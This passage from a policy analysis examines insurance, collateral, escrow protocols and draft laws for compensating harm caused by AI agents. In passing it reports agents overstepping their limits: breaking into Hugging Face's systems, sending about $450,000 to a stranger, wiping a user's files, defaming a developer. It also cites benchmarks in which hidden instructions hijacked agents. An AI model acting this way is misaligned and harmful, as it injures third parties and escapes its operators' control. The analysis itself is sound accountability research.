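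Cyber insurance also pays for little of the harm. Trout and colleagues report that it covers 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, and that even insured businesses recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach. Insurers pass half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), largely because one attack can hit so many customers. If AI insurance developed the same way, most deployers would still bear only part of the cost of their agents' failures, and victims would bear much of the rest.

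Even when insurers have good information, competition can weaken their standards, because an insurer that insists on precautions loses business when cover is plentiful. Insurers are also reluctant to share claims data that might give them an advantage. Trout and colleagues therefore want reinsurers and regulators to press for shared data and minimum standards. The proposal is sensible, but it implies that insurers left to themselves probably wouldn't regulate agents well.

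### What compulsory insurance would change

In a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's own think tank, more than 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers wanted cover for AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. They may not follow through, however, and small companies with few assets have little reason to buy cover that mainly protects other people. A legal requirement would make these companies buy it, and their claims would give insurers some of the data they lack, but it would also bring insurers customers who want only the cheapest policy that satisfies the law.

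Making insurance compulsory would also change who buys it. Suppose 500 careful deployers have expected losses of $5,000 a year each and 500 careless ones have expected losses of $20,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge at least the average, $12,500. If insurance is voluntary, many careful deployers will refuse to pay that, and the price will rise towards $20,000 as they leave. This happened in Xu and colleagues' simulated market. Compulsory insurance keeps the careful deployers in, but each of them then pays $7,500 a year towards the careless ones' accidents. An insurer that learned to recognise careful deployers could win them by charging $8,000, so insurers would still have some incentive to distinguish the two groups.

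Trout favours compulsory insurance only for developers of the most advanced models. They would have to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout thinks a broad, shallow mandate would be worse. Thousands of small deployers couldn't easily copy this arrangement, because a jointly owned insurer works best when a few members can watch one another closely.

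Compulsory insurance would also turn an insurer's refusal into a ban. In 2012 the United States and its allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off the insurance that ports demand. Insurers could have a similar effect on AI businesses without intending it. If no insurer wants to spend time on a three-person company with no track record, the company must close, even if its agent does more good than harm. It can't appeal, because an insurer has no duty to weigh the public's interest in having more competitors.

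A legislature would have to decide whether insurers could exclude shared failures. Allowing the exclusion would leave victims without cover in the worst year, but banning it might push premiums towards the $109,000 in the table or lead insurers to stop selling the policy. CSIS recommends preparing a government guarantee for the largest losses, like the ones the United States created for nuclear accidents in 1957 and terrorism in 2002.

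If any failure would hit all 1,000 deployers at once, having private insurers pay the first $50 million and the government pay the other $950 million would lower the premium to about $5,500. But the government would take on 95% of the expected loss, or $9.5 million a year. Unless it charged deployers for this, taxpayers would pay for risks that deployers chose to run.

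## Collateral and escrow built into agent transactions

Insurers and sureties usually decide claims by hand. Some researchers and companies want software to do this instead, by locking up money before an agent acts and paying the customer under rules both sides accepted in advance. These systems could settle small claims within days at almost no cost. But they protect only the agent's own customer, and nobody has shown that they make deployers more careful.

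### Changing $10 into Canadian dollars

The Agentic Risk Standard is a set of rules for paying an agent and for compensating its customer if the job goes wrong. Hua, Peng and colleagues published it as open-source software in April 2026. In their example, a customer tells his AI assistant to change $10 into Canadian dollars by a deadline. The assistant hires an agent from another company, the deployer.

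1. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the deployer asks for $2, and they settle on $2. Both sign an agreement that defines the task and what counts as success. Every later step refers to a digital fingerprint of this agreement, so neither side can quietly change it.
2. The $2 fee goes into escrow, which means that a neutral party or program holds it until the job succeeds or fails.
3. The deployer's agent asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and requires $1 of collateral.
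4. Andy pays the premium and the deployer locks up the $1. If the deployer refuses, Andy can cancel or go ahead without cover.
5. The assistant approves the release of the $10, and either Andy or the underwriter must approve it too.
6. The agent changes the money and submits the bank's receipt as evidence.
7. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the deployer receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim for the $10, up to the limit of the cover.

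If the agent loses the whole $10 and the cover is complete, Andy ends up only $0.20 worse off. The deployer loses its fee and the $1 of collateral, and the underwriter pays the other $9. None of the standard's steps requires the deployer to repay that $9, so the arrangement is more like insurance with a $1 deductible than a surety bond. Andy, not the deployer, pays the premium, so a high premium hurts a careless deployer only if it drives customers away.

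Escrow alone would not have been enough here, because it protects only the fee. It works for a job such as making slides, where the fee is all the customer can lose. But to change money, Andy also has to hand over the $10 before he can see the result.

### How much collateral, and at what price

To test the standard, Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated an underwriter that follows two formulas. Let M be the money at risk and q the underwriter's estimate of the chance that the agent loses it. The collateral is a share σ of the money at risk:

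collateral = σ × M, where σ = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(q − m)))

The share rises with the estimated risk and reaches one half when q equals m. The number s sets how sharply it rises around that point. The premium then pays for the loss that the collateral would not cover:

premium = q × (1 − σ) × M × (1 + λ)

Here λ is an extra charge for costs and profit. The underwriter can also misjudge the risk. If the true chance of failure is p, the underwriter's estimate is q = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp, where fn is the rate at which the underwriter mistakes bad jobs for good ones and fp is the rate of the opposite mistake.

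The table applies these formulas to a $1,000 job, with m at 20%, s at 10 and no extra charge. The last column uses the simulation's assumption that 90% of deployers would post a negligible amount of collateral but only 10% would post the full sum.

| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral | Premium | Deployers who would post it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $142 | $17 | 79% |
| 10% | $269 | $73 | 68% |
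| 20% | $500 | $100 | 50% |
| 50% | $953 | $24 | 14% |

The premium is low for the riskiest job because the deployer's own money covers nearly all of the loss. Having that much at stake would give deployers a strong reason to take care, but most would turn the job down. The system also imposes a cost on careful deployers, since with these settings even an agent that never failed would need $119 of collateral.

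The simulation assumes that when a deployer refuses to post collateral, half of the customers go ahead without cover. Of the customers who want cover for the riskiest job in the table, 14% would get it, 43% would cancel and 43% would go ahead unprotected. A high collateral requirement stops many bad jobs, but it also leaves the customers who go ahead with them without cover.

### Users' losses and the underwriter's solvency

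The simulation ran 5,000 jobs for each setting. The typical job was worth about $55, and agents failed 15% of the time on average. When the underwriter judged risk perfectly and added no extra charge, customers bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. But the underwriter finished about $1,400 in debt, because a fair premium covers claims only on average. An extra charge of 10% left it about $3,400 ahead. When it charged double the fair premium, customers covered only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

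Misjudging risk did far more damage. An underwriter that mistook every bad job for a good one provided cover for free and lost more than $67,000. With errors of this kind, customers' losses fell by as much as 91%, but only because the simulated underwriter kept paying after its money had run out. Wenyue Hua told Fortune that the standard makes user protection "deterministic, not probabilistic" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*), but this is true only while the underwriter can pay.

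The figures for customers' losses also leave out the premiums they paid. If premiums are fairly priced, customers as a group fund much of their own compensation, so the 61% figure overstates their gain.

In the simulation, failures fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the extra charge, because deployers refused to post collateral for some risky jobs, so those jobs didn't happen. The drop follows largely from the assumption about how often deployers refuse. The simulation also fixed each agent's chance of failure in advance, so it can't show whether having money at stake would make a deployer add a check or limit its agent's access. It also didn't count the benefits customers missed when a job that would have succeeded didn't go ahead.

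Hua, Peng and colleagues say they did not try to match real failure rates, so their results show how premiums, collateral and solvency affect one another, not how much real customers would save. Three of the seven authors work for companies in this market: two for t54.ai, which publishes the code, and one for Virtuals, which has its own system for paying agents. The team nevertheless acknowledges that the hard part is estimating risk, not moving the money. Insurers that price agents by hand have the same problem.

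### A promise that a program can check

In verifiable agent insurance, the deployer backs a promise with its own money, without an underwriter. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, give the example of an email assistant whose deployer promises that the assistant will write only to people on a list. The deployer backs the promise with a reserve of 1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and sets a payout of 0.1 ether for each proven violation. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, which makes it very hard for one party to alter. A program on the blockchain holds the money and a fingerprint of the promise, so the deployer can't rewrite the promise later.

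While the agent works, software in the deployer's system records each action and sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the record so far. A customer who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge and puts down a deposit, which goes to the deployer if the challenge fails. The deployer then has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. The verifier checks the record against the fingerprints and runs a program that looks for emails to anyone outside the list. The customer receives the payout if the program finds such an email, or if the deployer sends no record or an altered one.

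This partly solves the problem that the company facing a claim usually holds the evidence. In two trial challenges on a live network, the deployer deleted a forbidden action from its records before posting their final fingerprint. The customer won only in the trial where it had kept the signed fingerprints. Filing a challenge cost about half a cent, and the verifier could check a record of 10,000 actions in under half a second.

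The signatures don't protect against a deployer that misconfigures the recording software or tampers with it. The system assumes that the deployer does neither and that the verifier is honest.

### What the program caught, and what it missed

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested the idea on recorded runs from three existing sets of agent tests. In the first set, attackers hid instructions in the material an agent read. In the second, agents served airline and shop customers, and in the third they did office work. The researchers wrote promises to match each set's rules and counted how often the program found at least one violation in a run that contained one. They then had the agents in the second and third sets keep more structured records, for example by logging the customer's approval of each exact action.

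| Test | Runs with a violation | Caught with ordinary records | Caught with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 427 | 93% | Not tested |
| Customer service | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| Office work | 8 | 38% | 38% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of tests. The program was very good at spotting a payment or message to an unapproved recipient, and 60% of the runs with violations came from the test where this was the main danger. In customer service, which is closer to what many businesses use agents for, it missed four in ten violations even with better records. The 79.8% figure also assumes that structured records would not have changed the results of the first test.

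Most of the remaining misses in customer service involved what the agent told the customer. In 81 runs, the verifier would have had to work out whether a statement came from the agent's tools, from the customer or from neither. In another 17, it would have had to judge whether a request was one the agent could handle. Both tasks require understanding ordinary language. Jake Moffatt would have received no payout for the same reason, since Air Canada's chatbot harmed him by misdescribing its refund policy.

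About 7% of runs without a violation set off a false alarm. In one, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in his message. The program flagged the email because her address was not on the structured list. Fifteen of the 22 false alarms had similar causes, and the other seven came from ambiguous rules.

A 7% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for an agent that rarely fails. In 10,000 sessions with ten real violations, the program might catch eight and also flag about 700 sessions in which nothing went wrong. Wrongful payouts might be fewer than that, because many customers wouldn't claim over an email they had asked for and these tests contain more awkward cases than ordinary use. Even so, most of the reserve could go to people the agent had not harmed.

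Three AI models decided by majority vote which customer-service and office runs contained violations. Their verdicts matched those of two human reviewers in 27 of 30 customer-service runs and 24 of 30 office runs. But the models found only one of the five violations that the reviewers found in the office sample, so the office results are too unreliable to show much about misses or false alarms.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues also consider nine real incidents. A payment limit would have caught an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000, by its operator's estimate, after the stranger asked for about $320. The system would have been less effective against an agent that wiped a user's files with a general command, because the record shows the command but not which files it would delete. No program of this kind could decide whether another agent had defamed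 a software developer in an article it published.

### Two draft standards for Ethereum

Developers are also writing common rules so that agents from different companies can find, hire and pay each other on Ethereum. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed three public registers for agents' identities, customers' feedback and independent checks of agents' work. A later Ethereum text, also titled *ERC-8004*, lets customers and checkers give scores from 0 to 100. It leaves payments and the forfeiture of collateral to other systems.

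These registers would give deployers a reputation to lose, but only a weak one. According to the text, people can still use fake identities to inflate an agent's score. Customers also need the agent's signed permission to leave feedback, so outsiders harmed by the agent can't leave any. The required entry includes the agent's name and description but not its owner's legal name, and the owner can transfer the agent. A victim who wanted to sue would learn much less from these registers than from a government register of businesses.

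Under *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the client puts the fee for a job in escrow, the provider (in effect the deployer) submits the work, and an evaluator named at the start decides whether to release the fee or refund it. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, the client gets the fee back. There is no appeal. The client may also act as evaluator, so a dishonest client could take the work, reject it and get the fee back.

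The basic rules don't require the provider to post collateral, but developers can add this requirement by attaching a separate program called a hook. In the draft's example of a currency exchange, the client's money goes straight to the provider, who must deposit the new currency before submitting the job. If the provider keeps the money and never submits the job, the client recovers only the service fee at the deadline. If Andy had used this version, he would have got his $2 back but lost his $10.

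### Who should receive a forfeited bond

In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, the developer of a small system called Idios objected that "the provider risks nothing". Idios makes both sides lock up money for each job, and the winner of a dispute collects both sums. Workers can also post a separate, longer-lasting bond, which goes to the project's treasury if they lose. The developer first wrote that this had led to far fewer disputes, then withdrew the claim, explaining that the mechanism should have this effect but nobody had measured it.

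AgentBond, which another developer proposed in the same *ERC-8183* discussion, would send the provider's forfeited bond to the client. Other designs burn (destroy) the money. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) argues against burning and would pay the client up to the amount of harm that a ruling establishes. Moonbeam planned to sell such guarantees but had not yet launched them. The first version of IETF's *PACT* (2026), a draft protocol for agents, gave a defrauded buyer nothing from a forfeited bond. The revised version compensates the buyer before it pays anyone else a reward or burns what is left.

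A provider loses the same $100 whether its bond goes to the client or is burned (destroyed). The one advantage of burning it is that nobody gains from a false claim. If the client receives the bond and also evaluates the work, it can reject good work and collect both a refund and the bond. A provider could also pose as its own client and recover its bond before real victims claim. These risks justify requiring an independent evaluator and proof of loss, but they don't justify destroying money that could compensate the customer.

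A bond could both compensate the client and make the provider bear the full loss. Suppose a failure costs the client $30, and claims succeed for 64% of failures, the share that the Carnegie Mellon program caught with ordinary records. If the provider forfeits $30 each time a claim succeeds, it pays only about $19 per failure on average. Forfeiting $47 would raise that average to the full $30. The client could receive $30 of each forfeited bond, and the system could destroy the other $17 so that the client would not profit from being harmed.

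Customers may never widely adopt voluntary checks. Moonbeam cites one participant's count of 12 requests to resolve a job across 96,475 registered agents. This suggests that customers almost never use the checks, but it doesn't show that they refuse to, because many of those agents may have done no work.

### The cost of locked money

Collateral that software already holds is easier to collect than a debt. The deployer can't spend it or move it abroad, and a customer with a $50 claim doesn't need a lawyer to collect it. Fees matter more when claims are this small. AgentBond's developer estimated that processing a job costs $10 to $30 on Ethereum's main network, which is more than Andy's whole exchange could justify. The estimate for cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum was $0.01 to $0.05.

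The main cost of collateral is tying up the money, and it rises with the time customers have to complain. A deployer that handles 1,000 jobs a day, with $100 of collateral each, has about $4,200 locked up if each job settles within an hour. If customers get a week to notice mistakes, it has $700,000 locked up, which costs $70,000 a year at 10% interest. Surety bonds for the same amount might cost a deployer with good credit $7,000 to $14,000, if sureties charged the 1% to 2% that low-risk mortgage brokers paid. Locked collateral therefore suits jobs whose results are obvious immediately, such as a currency exchange, much better than jobs whose faults take months to appear.

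Locking up money as collateral or in escrow can make a deployer more careful only if the money is new to the business or the owners would otherwise have taken it out.

Reserves can easily be smaller than the harm. Verifiable agent insurance lets each deployer choose the size of its reserve and pays claims in the order customers file them. If the reserve runs out, later claimants wait until somebody adds more money, and the software can't force the deployer to add it. The payout is also a fixed sum, so a customer who lost $10 and one who lost $10,000 to the same kind of violation would receive the same amount.

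### Provoked failures and dishonest judges

A fixed payout rewards anyone who can easily make an agent fail. The contract pays once per session for each promise, so a customer who learned how to trick the email assistant could empty its 1-ether reserve in ten sessions. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues accept such claims because, they argue, an agent should keep its promises whatever a user types. That reasoning would suit a separate prize for finding flaws, but these claims draw on the reserve meant for people with real losses. Paying only for proven losses would remove most of the temptation, but someone would have to assess each loss, making claims slower and more expensive.

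The deployer can cheat as well. If it knows a reliable way to make its agent break a promise, it can trigger the failure in its own sessions and pay the reserve back to itself. Customers can see on the blockchain that the reserve is gone, but perhaps only after they have been harmed. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that this works only once, because it ruins the deployer's reputation, but that may not deter a deployer that is about to close or can start again under another name.

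All of these systems still require trust in whoever judges the work. One proposal in the *ERC-8183* discussion would require evaluators to stake their own money and would select them partly at random, so that a client couldn't pick a friendly one. Its author notes that an evaluator must have more to lose than to gain by cheating. For example, a $500 stake gives little protection on a $10,000 job if the provider can offer the evaluator a $1,000 bribe.

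### Who can claim

Automated claims seem most useful for small, frequent losses that a signed record can prove, such as the $50 overspend on each concert ticket. A surety may find such a claim too small to investigate, while a program can settle it by comparing two numbers. But the claimant has to be part of the transaction. The Agentic Risk Standard compensates the customer who requested the job, *ERC-8183* refunds the client, and verifiable agent insurance pays a claimant registered for the session. A merchant that had to cover the overspend would need to be included in the agreement to claim.

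Collateral may also be taken from the wrong deployer when one agent relies on another's work. Under an add-on proposed in the *ERC-8183* discussion, if one agent's bad work causes a second agent to fail, the client can claim only against the second agent's collateral, unless the client has also bought cover on the first. The second agent's deployer may then forfeit money for a mistake it didn't make.

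Third parties outside the transaction receive none of the collateral. Hugging Face, for example, had no agreement with OpenAI and no signed records of what the agents did. Even if OpenAI had put up $100 million as collateral for a promise that its agents would not break into other companies' systems, only a registered user of those agents could have filed a challenge, and the user in that case was OpenAI itself.

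## Laws and draft laws on registering, capitalising and insuring agents

*Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), by the California lawyer Curtis Karnow, proposed a way to compensate strangers as well as customers harmed by AI agents. Karnow expected agents from many companies to interact so closely that nobody could prove which one had caused a loss. Developers would therefore submit their agents to a "Turing Registry", which would assess and certify each agent and charge a premium that rose with its autonomy. The registry would pay for harm involving a certified agent, regardless of fault. Karnow hoped businesses would refuse to deal with uncertified agents, so that developers would join without a law requiring it, but nobody built the registry.

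In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider compulsory insurance for robots, modelled on car insurance, with a fund for victims whom no policy covered. In 2020 Parliament proposed a narrower rule that would have made businesses operating high-risk AI strictly liable for harm and required them to insure against it. The Commission's 2022 draft of an AI liability directive left out both duties and would mainly have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data without proving fault, but not for purely financial loss, and the directive doesn't require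 anyone to insure.

As of early December 2026, no statute in force appears to require a business to post a bond, carry insurance or hold capital because it deploys AI agents. Deployers must still follow the rules of their trade. For example, a deployer that holds customers' money may need a money-transmitter licence, which most US states grant only if the applicant posts a bond. The closest thing to a capital rule for agents is a draft bill in Delaware.

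### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's June 2026 draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage without routine human supervision. AICs could operate only in a supervised trial, or "sandbox", lasting 30 months, and each test would have to end within 24 months. An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking.

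Each AIC has one owner, called the member, which designates the agent, provides the money and receives the profits. In the sandbox, the member must be a company or another legal entity organised in Delaware, not an individual. The member can be a limited liability company, so its owners could have two companies, the AIC and the member, between the agent's debts and their own savings.

The member must put in enough cash at the start to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", and must add more whenever it falls short. An AIC meets this test if

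- it can continue as a going concern;
- it has sufficient capital for its business;
- it can pay its debts as they fall due;
- its total assets exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a minimum capital amount; and
- its cash, or securities nearly as liquid as cash, at least equals that minimum.

The draft leaves the minimum to Delaware's Secretary of State. It gives no figure or formula and doesn't require the minimum to rise with the harm an agent could do. A contingent liability, such as a guarantee or a pending lawsuit, is a debt that depends on a later event. An accident that hasn't happened yet would not normally count as one, so the two numerical conditions largely leave out the risk of accidents. The requirement of "sufficient capital" could cover that risk, but it is vague. A court might find $50,000 sufficient for a company that books restaurant tables and far too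 little for one that can alter other firms' records, but neither company could be sure beforehand.

Money that the AIC has pledged or locked up doesn't count as cash, so a company can't meet the minimum with money it has already promised to a lender. But it can't meet the minimum with money reserved for victims either, and the agent is free to spend the cash that does count. If the agent sends the AIC's whole balance to a fraudster, the money meant for unpaid suppliers is lost too, whereas a bond or a locked deposit would still be available to pay them.

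An AIC's profits need not make it safer for its creditors. The agent or the member can pay them out as long as the AIC still passes the test afterwards, so an AIC could earn millions and stay near its minimum.

Insurance is optional, and a policy doesn't count towards the minimum. If the minimum were $50,000, an AIC with $40,000 in cash and a $1 million policy would not meet it, while an uninsured one with $65,000 and few debts could. The committee that admits companies to the sandbox can attach conditions to its approval, so it could require insurance case by case. Applicants can also request exemptions from state regulations and licensing requirements, which the responsible agency must agree to. An exemption could in principle cover a bond that the applicant's human-run competitors have to post.

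### Admission, disclosure and suspension

The sandbox works much like a licence. An applicant must describe the risks to its customers and the public, explain how it would wind down the test, prove that both it and the AIC will have adequate capital, and swear that it can shut the agent down. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. The draft reserves two of the committee's ten voting seats for people with experience in developing or using AI.

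The draft doesn't prescribe any test of the agent itself. The member can later change the agent's abilities or training without amending the company's operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of them stays accurate. A change that took the AIC beyond its approved application would be grounds for suspension, but an ordinary model update might not be, even if it made the agent more error-prone.

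An AIC in the sandbox can deal only with other legal entities, so consumers, who are least able to judge an agent or absorb a loss, couldn't be its customers. It could still harm them as third parties. The applicant must tell the committee about such risks, but nobody has to warn the people who face them.

Before dealing with another business, the AIC must disclose the member's name and contact details, its registration number, the limits on liability, the end date of the test and how to complain. It must also state that Delaware doesn't endorse it. It doesn't have to disclose how much capital it has or whether it is insured, which a supplier offering 30 days' credit would most want to know. The supplier would have to ask the AIC, because the draft exempts records submitted to the sandbox's regulators from the state's freedom-of-information law.

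Disputes over these transactions could go only to Delaware's Court of Chancery. A supplier in Oregon with an unpaid $2,000 invoice would have to sue in Delaware, which might easily cost more than $2,000.

The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary appoints, can suspend the member's participation immediately and order the AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it has broken the rules or is about to. A creditor can also ask the court to dissolve an AIC that lacks adequate capital, but someone has to notice the shortfall first, and the draft leaves the committee to decide how often members must report.

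### When the member has to pay

The member isn't liable for the AIC's debts merely because it owns the company. If the AIC had adequate capital when the AI agent acted, claimants also can't hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was the member's instrument or, under agency law, its agent. If the AIC didn't have adequate capital, claimants can make those arguments but still have to prove them.

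Two supporters of the draft, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that the member loses its protection if it fails to capitalise the company. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a start-up that sells AI compliance software, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Their rule is simpler and more generous to victims than the draft's liability section, which only removes a defence.

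Even with adequate capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" to include conduct that the member should have known was illegal. The member is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Because these rules cover what the member should have known, they give it a reason to monitor its agent.

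Neither exception applies if the agent makes an honest mistake within the AIC's stated purpose. The victim's best chance would probably be to sue the member for carelessness, since the draft preserves liability for the member's own conduct. Courts would have to decide whether, for example, it was negligent to give an agent access to other firms' records without anyone checking its work.

The draft also helps claimants prove their case against the AIC itself by presuming that the AIC knows whatever its agent can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. These presumptions could matter in a fraud claim, which usually depends on what the defendant knew and intended. But a claimant who wins can collect no more from the AIC than it has.

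### One failed company

Suppose the three-person company from the earlier example, with $200,000 in assets, moves its record-updating agent into an AIC. The Secretary of State has set the minimum at $50,000, and the company puts in $80,000 in cash. The AIC owes a cloud provider $10,000 and owes the state $1,000 in annual tax. The AIC passes the test because $80,000 is more than the $61,000 it needs to cover its debts and the minimum.

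The agent then corrupts the records of a business that has no contract with the AIC, causing $1,000,000 of harm. The state's tax comes first in an insolvency. If the other two creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims, and nobody has legal costs, the possible results are as follows.

| | Stranger, owed $1,000,000 | Cloud provider, owed $10,000 | Left for the three-person company |
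|---|---|---|---|
| No AIC, and the company runs the agent itself | $198,000 | $1,980 | $0 |
| AIC, and the member's protection holds | $78,200 | $780 | $120,000 |
| AIC, and the member must contribute everything it has | $197,000 | $1,970 | $0 |
| AIC with $1,000,000 of liability insurance | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $189,000, less the premium |

If the member's protection holds, forming the AIC costs the stranger about $120,000, which the three-person company keeps. The company also has less reason to take care. Because it has only $80,000 at stake, the $6,000 check on the agent's riskier actions saves it $1,200 a year in expected damages, down from $3,000.

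It is unclear whether the member's limited liability would hold. The member must keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf. After the accident the AIC owes $1,011,000 and has $80,000. Read literally, the duty now requires the member to put in more than $981,000, which would leave the member with no protection. But another section says the member isn't liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The drafters can hardly have meant one section to remove the limited liability that another grants, but a court would have to decide where the duty stops. Depending on that decision, the stranger could recover $78,200 or $197,000.

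The case is simpler if the AIC was already short of money before the accident. Suppose the agent had spent $40,000 on advertising the week before, leaving the AIC with $40,000. The member should have added a little over $21,000, and creditors could force it to. The stranger could also argue that the AIC was merely the member's instrument, and might get at the rest of the member's money that way. For this to work, the stranger would need to know how much cash the AIC had on the day of the accident.

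Evidence may also be missing for old claims. If a dissolved AIC publishes a notice in one Delaware newspaper, victims it hasn't contacted directly have three years to sue, but the member has to keep records for only two years after it leaves the sandbox. A business that discovers corrupted records in the third year could still have time to sue but find that the evidence is gone.

### Criticism of the draft, and where it stands

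The liability protection has drawn the most criticism. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it seemed too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC protects its owner the way any limited liability company does.

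That comparison is partly fair. An ordinary Delaware limited liability company needs no minimum capital, and its owners already have limited liability. A deployer that now runs its agent through one with no assets would have to put more money at risk in an AIC. But the draft also gives the member extra protection, because adequate capital rules out claims based on agency law or on the AIC being the member's instrument. This trade-off is bad for victims if the minimum is low, but could be good for them if the minimum reflected the harm each agent might do.

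Supporters also argue that an AIC would give victims somebody to sue. Courts and legislatures have generally treated the deployer as responsible for its software, so Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, overstates the problem when he says that no party is clearly accountable today when agents' transactions go wrong. But the draft would make the deployer easier to find by requiring a named member, a staffed office in Delaware that accepts lawsuits, and a signed record of every action the agent takes. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that agents will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Some might, but operators who want to hide are the least likely to apply for a supervised trial.

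Another concern is who designed the plan. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a public-private partnership, led by Norm Ai, that is developing the framework for companies to use AICs. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the case for the plan came from the official who would run it and the founder of the firm helping to build it. Norm Ai could gain customers if companies run by agents become common. Its involvement is a reason for someone without a stake in AICs to set the capital rules, though it doesn't make the draft wrong, and a state may need outside help with a new technology.

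Delaware also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees bring it more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The Secretary of State would chair the committee that admits AICs and set their minimum capital. A high minimum protects creditors but discourages companies from forming, so the Secretary would have to weigh victims' interests against the state's income.

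On 26 October James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor requesting documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. According to TechSpot, Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house to pass.

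### Registering agents with the Federal Trade Commission

Some supporters of registration aren't trying to create a new kind of company. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, argues that markets depend on knowing who is responsible for a transaction. A company has to register and give an address where it can be served with a lawsuit, but an agent can trade without any such record. Hadfield would require agents to have a registered identity that can be traced to someone who is legally responsible. This would give claimants someone to sue, though that person may have no money to pay them.

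The federal register of agents mentioned earlier comes from Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which covers agents that act for users on large online platforms. Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft on 29 June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) report that he has since introduced it as bill number 5051, citing the attack on Hugging Face. The bill is mainly about competition. Platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to give a user's chosen agent access on fair terms. A large retailer, for example, couldn't admit its own shopping agent and block everyone else's.

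In return, the agent's provider would owe duties to the user. According to DLA Piper, the provider could not run the agent in a way that benefited itself at the user's expense, caused reasonably foreseeable harm or went against the user's directions or expectations. It also could not sell the user's data or hand its authority to another company without specific permission. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the bill from Senator Mark Warner's office, calls this a duty of loyalty.

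A duty of loyalty covers a failure that the hypothetical purchasing bond missed. If the agent in the earlier hotel example chose the worse room because the hotel paid a commission, it may have broken this duty even though it stayed within the customer's limit. This would be harder to prove than exceeding the limit, because someone would have to show why the agent chose that hotel. The commission alone wouldn't prove a breach if the agent had a good reason for its choice.

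Neither Warner's summary nor DLA Piper's account of the draft mentions a requirement for a bond, insurance or minimum capital. The Federal Trade Commission could remove a disloyal provider from the register or take other enforcement action. Losing access to the largest platforms would be a severe penalty for a shopping service that hoped to stay in business, but it wouldn't repay the customers of a provider that had run out of money.

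The register would also depend on technology that, as Tech Policy Press observed, wasn't yet in place. The bill would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to identify ways for a platform to check an agent's registration, see what the user has allowed the agent to do and learn immediately if the user has withdrawn permission.

The act would have done little about the attack that Warner cited, because OpenAI's agents weren't acting for a consumer or asking a platform for access. A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, is more relevant because it would require secure testing of advanced models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine describe the bill's incident-reporting system as voluntary.

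### Bills that extend liability

Two other bills would make more companies liable, but neither is known to require them to show that they can pay through a bond, insurance or capital. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue developers, and in some cases deployers, over defective AI systems under federal product-liability rules. It would also restrict contract terms that limit this liability.

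A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable when a model injured someone who hadn't used it, if the model's conduct would have been wrongful had a human done it. The victim wouldn't have had to prove that the developer was careless. The bill didn't require insurance, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has advocated this kind of liability, has also argued for making insurance compulsory.

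In the example of the corrupted records, this kind of liability law could help the stranger more than Delaware's capital test would. A developer the size of OpenAI could pay the whole $1,000,000 and would have a reason to make its model safer for every deployer. The law would help much less if the developer were also small, or if the three-person company had modified a freely downloadable model and legally become its developer.

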